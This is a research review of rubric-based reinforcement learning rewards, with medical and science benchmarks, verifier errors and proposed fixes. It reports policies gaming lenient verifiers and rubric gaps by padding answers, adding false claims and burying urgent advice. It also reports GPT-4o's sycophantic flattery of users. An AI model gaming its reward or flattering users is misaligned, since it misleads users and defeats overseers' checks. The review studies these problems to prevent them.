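Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each set. Compared with training on a judge's single rating of each answer from 1 to 10, training with rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer one rating, instead of the rating being a weighted sum of scores for each rubric item.

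Criteria written for each prompt worked better than four general criteria, including correctness and conciseness, used for every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues attribute the difference to prompt-specific requirements and common mistakes that general criteria miss.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies a similar method to following instructions. For each of 130,000 user requests, a large model read sample answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. A judge then scored pairs of new answers on every item, using a short program to help when code could check the item. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with DPO to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average in each pair.

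In the table, InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well answers meet the detailed requirements of an instruction. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more general requests and compare the answers with another model's.

| Feedback used in training | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork, a reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
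| Judge without checklists | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists were the only kind of feedback that improved the model on all five of the study's benchmarks. Skywork, which gives each answer a single score, did better on general requests but made the model worse at meeting several requirements at once. Checklists based on actual failures in sample answers produced a somewhat better policy than checklists the large model wrote from the request alone. The policy scored 75.3 rather than 72.8 on FollowBench and about the same on InFoBench.

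The checklists had gaps too. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic text, and in a suitable tone. Checklist scores were also less accurate than Skywork on pairs of answers that test safety, identifying the better answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork.

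### When the verifier misjudges a criterion

A policy can earn reward it doesn't deserve because the verifier credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric has no criterion for a serious fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They had stronger models grade the same answers with the same rubric to find verifier errors, and had strong models compare answers with and without the rubric to find gaps in it.

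They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and science prompts, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). On medical criteria, the weak verifier agreed with the majority of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) 82.9% of the time, and the strong verifier did so 92.1% of the time.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the weighted share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three reference judges rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The policy was increasingly learning to write answers that only appeared to meet the criteria. The share rose similarly in medicine for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and 19% and 28% in science.

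Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many:

- In 36% of cases, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that gave a recommendation without the required explanation of a difference.
- In 35%, it credited something that the answer implied or left incomplete.
- In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

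Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no stronger judge. They measured how closely the policy's usual answers resembled those it wrote with the rubric in its prompt. With the weak verifier, the resemblance stopped growing at about the time the reference judges' scores peaked, even though the verifier's scores kept rising. This check and the count of rejected criteria both depend on the rubric, so neither can detect a fault the rubric leaves out.

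### When the rubric has no criterion for the fault

The reference judges compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier with the base model's answers on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it. Excluding ties, the two verdicts agreed on only 27.8% of prompts.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

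| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | -0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | -2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | -1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | -0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | -1.02 |

The displacement view predicts this pattern, in which one quality improves and the others get worse. A stronger verifier made the decline smaller but didn't prevent it. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

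Answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more of the criteria for including something tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false medical claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of these criteria met (-0.01). This suggests that answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims, not because each claim became less reliable.

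### Why rubrics reward inclusion

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify nearly 13,000 medical criteria by what the verifier must check. Presence criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, disclaimer or certain style, while absence criteria penalize faults such as false statements or prohibited content.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met by base model | Met by trained model |
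|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

With these weights, the improvement on presence criteria added about 13.4 points to a reward with a maximum of 100, while the decline on absence criteria subtracted about 0.2.

Safety disclaimers improved more than any other category, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can easily satisfy these criteria by adding the same advice about seeing a doctor to almost any answer. Performance on criteria that prohibit particular content fell from 59.4% to 53.0%, so some faults became more common even though the rubric listed them. Wu and colleagues also saw listed faults become more common when they gave relevance too little weight.

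Scores on correctness criteria rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%, which seems to conflict with the lower ratings for factual correctness. These criteria made up only 3.6% of the weight, so many rubrics probably had none, whereas the judges rated every answer for correctness.

It is easier to list what an answer should contain than what might be wrong with it, because a rubric writer can turn each point of a good reference answer into a criterion. A criterion for the correct dose also catches every wrong dose, but it doesn't catch false statements about things the reference answer never mentions, and those could be about almost anything. An answer can also mislead by being overconfident, or bury good advice in irrelevant text. Gunjal and colleagues point out that writing useful fault criteria requires anticipating what the model will get wrong. Those mistakes can change during training.

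About 13% of the medical criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* were pitfalls, but many probably targeted omissions. The instructions for writing medical rubrics required each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the pitfall in the bicarbonate example is about a missing warning. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained with and without the pitfalls, and the HealthBench score was 37.2% both times. They suspect that the pitfalls, which a language model had written, weren't specific enough to penalize real mistakes.

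Image models penalized only for false statements could leave things out without penalty. A rubric that mainly lists what a response should contain reverses that incentive, because a model loses points for omissions but often not for false additions.

### Whether missing criteria cause the harm

Mahmoud and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. They trained one policy for each combination of subject and verifier, and no run changed the balance between presence and absence criteria. The decline might therefore have other causes.

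The judges are also models, and they had criteria even "without the rubric." Their prompt defined the five qualities in the table, emphasized factual correctness, and included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The experiment therefore compared a detailed list of contents with a short general list that included common faults. The reference judges agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but the researchers didn't check the overall preferences against people's.

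The reversal was weaker on HealthBench's questions. The trained model's score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, while the judges without a rubric rated its answers 0.24 points lower overall. HealthBench's criteria come from physicians, but by Mahmoud and colleagues' count, 76.1% of the criteria's weight rewards answers for including something. A higher HealthBench score, such as the one in *Rubrics as Rewards*, therefore doesn't rule out a loss of quality elsewhere. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement, because a longer answer can't earn partial credit on a multiple-choice question.

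Ryu and colleagues later tested two changes to the rubrics, using the same starting model and medical prompts. After training on the standard rubric reward, the model's answers beat the original model's only 3.1% of the time. This rose to 8.5% when they raised the weights of the absence criteria, and to 4.3% when they instead added two general criteria to every rubric, one for correct claims and one for including only what is necessary. The low weight on listed faults therefore seems to explain little of the harm, at least for the weight increases they tried.

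The two general criteria may have failed because they were all-or-nothing. The training algorithm learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. If every answer contains at least one unnecessary sentence, they all fail the criterion, so it doesn't steer the policy toward the answer with the least padding. Ryu and colleagues' reward for necessary and correct sentences gives partial credit. It had done well on HealthBench, and it raised the win rate here to 68.0%.

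*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria, which lets an answer that misses the most important criterion make up the loss by meeting several easy ones. After rubric training in medicine, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's criteria for individual prompts rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria agreed on by physicians, which test whether an answer gets the key decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in the text.

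The researchers could see this incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming one more specific item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. In another experiment, they kept the wording of every criterion but gave credit only when an answer met all the criteria in a group. This recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The remaining loss could come from missing criteria or from still adding the group scores together.

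A quality that the rubric lists can also decline during training. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B on chat rubrics and tracked the few criteria about conciseness separately. The score on those criteria fell steadily while the total reward rose. Each rubric covered only two to five broad qualities, so a quality could earn reward on one prompt and nothing on the next.

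Even so, the chat model ended up better than it started. Its score on a newer version of Arena-Hard rose from 61.8 to a peak of 70.8, then averaged 67.4 over the last third of training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found that the harm depends on the task. The table shows how often each of two judges, working without a rubric, preferred the untrained model to the trained one in four areas.

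| Area | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, so rubric training doesn't always make answers worse overall. On science tasks, the judges disagreed so strongly that training appears to have helped the model according to one judge and harmed it according to the other.

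## Whether a better list of errors solves the problem

Filling the gaps in a list of errors is difficult because, as Mahmoud and colleagues point out, it is much harder to list the ways an answer can go wrong than the things it should contain. Most proposed repairs therefore combine the criteria differently, revise them during training, or add a broader judgment.

### Groups of criteria that must all hold

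*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributed much of the harm from medical rubrics to adding up the criteria. Its fix, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each prompt's criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

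One training prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233, and the group on recognizing an emergency has a weight of 59. An answer that presents the situation as non-urgent triggers that group's failure clause.

If an ordinary rubric subtracted 10 points for this fault, the answer could earn 7 of them back by describing whiplash and the other 3 with some minor detail. When the failure clause applies, the answer loses all 59 points and nothing else it says about the emergency can restore them, so its reward can't exceed 174/233, or about 75%. However, the groups' scores are still added together, so a better list of possible causes can make up for part of the loss.

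The table shows results for Qwen3-4B after medical training. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' separate criteria, and coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for individual prompts.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
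| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that ordinary training lost, and it also improved coverage. Shorter answers and new weights made little difference. The failure clauses added only 2.3 points, within the variation between training runs. Most of the gain came from no longer scoring each criterion separately, since a judge that read the original checklist and gave one overall score did equally well. In science, though, the overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

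The failure clauses had a clearer effect on the reward itself. When the researchers added an unjustified high-risk test to the untrained model's answers, the ordinary reward rose by 0.3 points and ProRubric's fell by 5.8. But the language model that wrote the clauses still had to anticipate what could go wrong.

ProRubric's answers also remained 17 points less appropriate than the untrained model's and more than three times as long. When given no rubric, one judge usually preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's, but another preferred the untrained model's in 80% of the pairs where its preference was consistent.

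*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) goes further and sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion, so no other content can make up for the failure. This works only if the criterion is already on the list. All-or-nothing rewards can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. When the ProRubric researchers put all the criteria in one group, every answer sampled for a prompt received the same reward about two thirds of the time.

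### Revising criteria during training

A rubric written before training can't include faults that nobody expected the policy to develop. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) therefore add criteria at every training step. A language model compares the current policy's answers with those of a reference model, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. Eight comparisons yield about eight new criteria per prompt.

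The researchers prove a limit on how far missing criteria can distort training. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the direction in which the complete list would push the policy's parameters, and $g_{\text{list}}$ the direction from the current list. Then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{list}} \rVert \le G \sum_{k\ \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

where $G$ measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers this limit. The result doesn't guarantee that the language model will find the right criteria, or that the actual distortion is as large as the limit.

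The next table gives win rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general requests.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score, no rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Rubrics plus fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Rubrics plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
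| Rubrics plus criteria from pairs of answers | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

In the last row, the reference model is the policy from the previous step. This version's lead over human-written rubrics on AlpacaEval shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4 after adjusting for length, which leaves it almost level with fixed general requirements. On Arena-Hard, the new criteria still have an advantage.

As with overall preferences, comparing answers reveals only faults that differ between them. The instructions also require the language model to base new criteria on the answers, not its own knowledge. When the reference is the starting model, this method is therefore better suited to finding faults that training makes more common (displacement) than faults that were already common (persistence).

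*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) also revises criteria, but because judges give credit for content that isn't there. Fan and Yoon had GPT-5.5 remove from an answer everything that met a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria it had originally accepted, and GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%. MetaRubric rewords unclear criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It also gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails.

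Every rewording in MetaRubric must preserve the original requirement, so the method does not add missing criteria. On HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B's accuracy score was 13.02 after training with MetaRubric and 10.56 after training with a fixed rubric. Keeping the wording and weights fixed within MetaRubric lowered the score by 3.17 points.

But when Fan and Yoon retrained the model from the start with the final rubric, it scored only 9.04, barely above the untrained model's 8.83, so the final rubric was not enough to reproduce the gain. Fan and Yoon suggest that matching the rubric to the policy's changing errors helps, although each result comes from a single training run.

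### Hiding criteria during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step. The judge scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. If the policy learns to open every answer with a neat summary because the judge then counts "well organized" as met, this trick earns a reward only when that criterion is active.

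The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in training and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge for evaluation. Hiding about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave Qwen3-8B late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The share of criteria that only the weaker judge accepted fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. The best scores reached during training changed much less, so the main benefit was a smaller decline later on.

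This method mostly addresses the judge's leniency. If no criterion covers a fault, no random selection of criteria will either, so the fault still has no effect on the reward. Hiding more criteria can also create new gaps. When Yang and colleagues hid about 60% of them in medicine, the score fell to 27.7, below the score with none hidden.

The stronger judge also used a rubric, so we can't tell from those scores whether other qualities improved. Xia and colleagues provide some evidence that other qualities can improve. With Qwen3-4B, hiding half the criteria raised the late-training average on Arena-Hard from 67.4 to 69.5 and on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond from 40.7 to 45.0. Giving each broad quality in the rubric equal influence raised the scores further, to 72.5 and 49.7. These gains required no new criteria, which suggests that part of the problem was how training used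 the existing ones.

### Adding a broader judgment

An open "other fault" field would let annotators report errors missing from the list. None of the studies discussed here compares reward models trained with and without such a field, so they can't show how much it would help. Developers could use the reports to mask the affected sentences even before creating new categories.

The closest evidence comes from Rezaei and colleagues, who used a language model to do the reporting. Criteria drawn from pairs of answers led to better results than criteria drawn from single answers. If the same is true of people, an open field may work better when annotators can compare two answers. The field would still not capture any fault that annotators overlook.

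An overall judgment could instead cover faults that no one has listed. The ProRubric researchers tested something close to this by adding to every checklist the criterion that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the ordinary reward and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, without reducing coverage.

That criterion has nearly the same requirements as the physicians' criteria, so these gains don't show that it covers unrelated faults. The training judge's verdicts on this supposedly general criterion also changed mainly when text was added. The judge marked it as unmet for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. This rose to 81.7% when the researchers added terms from the rubric, but only to 57.1% when they deleted the sentence with the most important advice.

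Xia and colleagues used Skywork, a reward model trained on preferences, to fill gaps in chat rubrics. They added to the reward only the part of Skywork's score that the rubric scores couldn't predict. For example, if Skywork rates an answer 1.5 standard deviations above the others for the same prompt, and the rubric scores predict a lead of 1.0, the remaining 0.5 is rescaled and counted as one more quality in the reward.

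This combination did better than training on either reward alone or on their sum. It avoids rewarding the same quality twice, but the unexplained part may contain Skywork's biases as well as real qualities missing from the rubric.

Ryu and colleagues avoid listing individual faults by requiring every sentence to be correct and necessary. Sentences that address the same rubric criterion split one unit of credit. If four sentences repeat the same warning, each gets a quarter of a unit. A sentence with too little total credit counts as unnecessary. The reward combines the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary with coverage of the rubric, using a weighted version of the F1 formula.

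A false statement on any subject can lower this reward, even if no rubric writer anticipated it. This helps explain why the method did much better than adding all-or-nothing criteria for correctness and necessity. But the reward covers only correctness and necessity, so it can miss a sentence that is rude but both correct and necessary. The judges were also less reliable on necessity than on correctness.

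### Reviewing outputs without the list

People can also look for problems in a model's outputs without following a list. OpenAI was already doing this in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

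According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), none of the evaluations required before release specifically tracked sycophancy, although the company's written principles for model behavior discouraged it. The existing evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

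The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-up is an overall judgment, and this case shows a risk of adding such judgments to other rewards, since they can encourage a fault that people like. OpenAI described several changes that may have contributed and did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

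OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception, hallucination or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and user tests look good. It planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it would also give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback.

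The testers' informal review picked up a problem that the formal evaluations missed, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. A review that isn't limited to the listed errors is useful only if its findings can change the training or stop a release. One case can't show how often such reviews catch unlisted errors or raise false alarms.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes a regular review process run by AI models. A model summarizes an agent's failed attempts at tasks, looks for recurring problems and turns them into new criteria. Tests then check whether the criteria distinguish failures from successes. A criterion becomes inactive when the fault it covers disappears and can return if the fault does. Because the process starts from failed attempts, it could miss a fault that doesn't stop the agent from completing the task, such as an overly flattering tone.

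### What longer lists cost

A longer list gives annotators more to learn, and each category that needs a separate check adds work. Rezaei and colleagues' human-written rubrics for 1,864 expert training prompts contained 33,554 criteria, an average of 18 per prompt. In JudgmentBench, lawyers took more than twice as long to score answers with rubrics as to pick the better of two answers. Neither study measured how the time changes as a list grows.

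More categories also give annotators more opportunities to disagree. Suppose two annotators have a 95% chance of agreeing on each category, independently of the others. They would agree on every category in a list of five 77% of the time, but in a list of 20 only 36% of the time. Each individual judgment is equally reliable in both lists, and clear definitions could improve agreement. The studies here don't directly test how agreement changes with the length of the list.

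Annotators must label a lot of text before a classifier can learn a rare error category. If one sentence in 100 contains a certain error, they must check about 20,000 sentences to find 200 examples. Splitting a common error into several narrow categories can create the same problem, because each category then has fewer examples.

Rubrics avoid the need to train a classifier for each category, but the policy still learns nothing from a criterion that every answer to a prompt fails or every answer meets. In *RuACT* (2026), Qwen3-4B met one such set of criteria 1.13% of the time, but 91.25% of the time when its prompt included them. The method gives these criteria to a frozen copy of the model and trains the policy, which doesn't see them, to match the copy's word-by-word predictions on the best answer written without the criteria. It also splits criteria that the policy always meets into more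 detailed ones, which makes the list longer.

Each new category also needs a weight. With three possible weights per category, three categories give 27 combinations and ten give 59,049. Developers can't train a policy for every combination, and Wu and colleagues showed that even one poorly chosen weight can make a listed error more common. In the ProRubric experiments, revised weights that tripled the importance of critical criteria did not improve appropriateness.

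### Which view the repairs support

The persistence view fits the finding that the high-risk test was not penalized under the ordinary medical rubric but lowered the reward under ProRubric. It also fits the gains from adding criteria during training. However, Rezaei and colleagues measured overall performance, not whether each new criterion removed the fault it described, so their results don't establish that adding a category reduces that particular error.

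Hiding criteria and scoring a whole checklist at once both improved answers without adding new categories, which is more favorable to the spillover view. But these methods made existing criteria harder to exploit, so the gains don't show that a policy trained to avoid one fault learns to avoid an unrelated one.

The displacement view best explains why the policy still wrote long answers after ProRubric training. ProRubric's groups reduced the reward for merely naming items, but substantive extra material could earn credit in another group, so the policy still had an incentive to add too much. When the researchers added such material to the untrained model's answers, the share that passed a check for redundancy fell by 25 to 38 percentage points, depending on the subject.

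The drift penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model, limits this kind of harm without lengthening the list. With ordinary rubric training, a strong penalty raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 49.3 but left coverage only 1.8 points above the untrained model's. ProRubric with a weaker penalty reached 48.0 for appropriateness and kept a coverage gain of 3.9 points. The better reward therefore allowed a larger gain in coverage for a similar loss of appropriateness.
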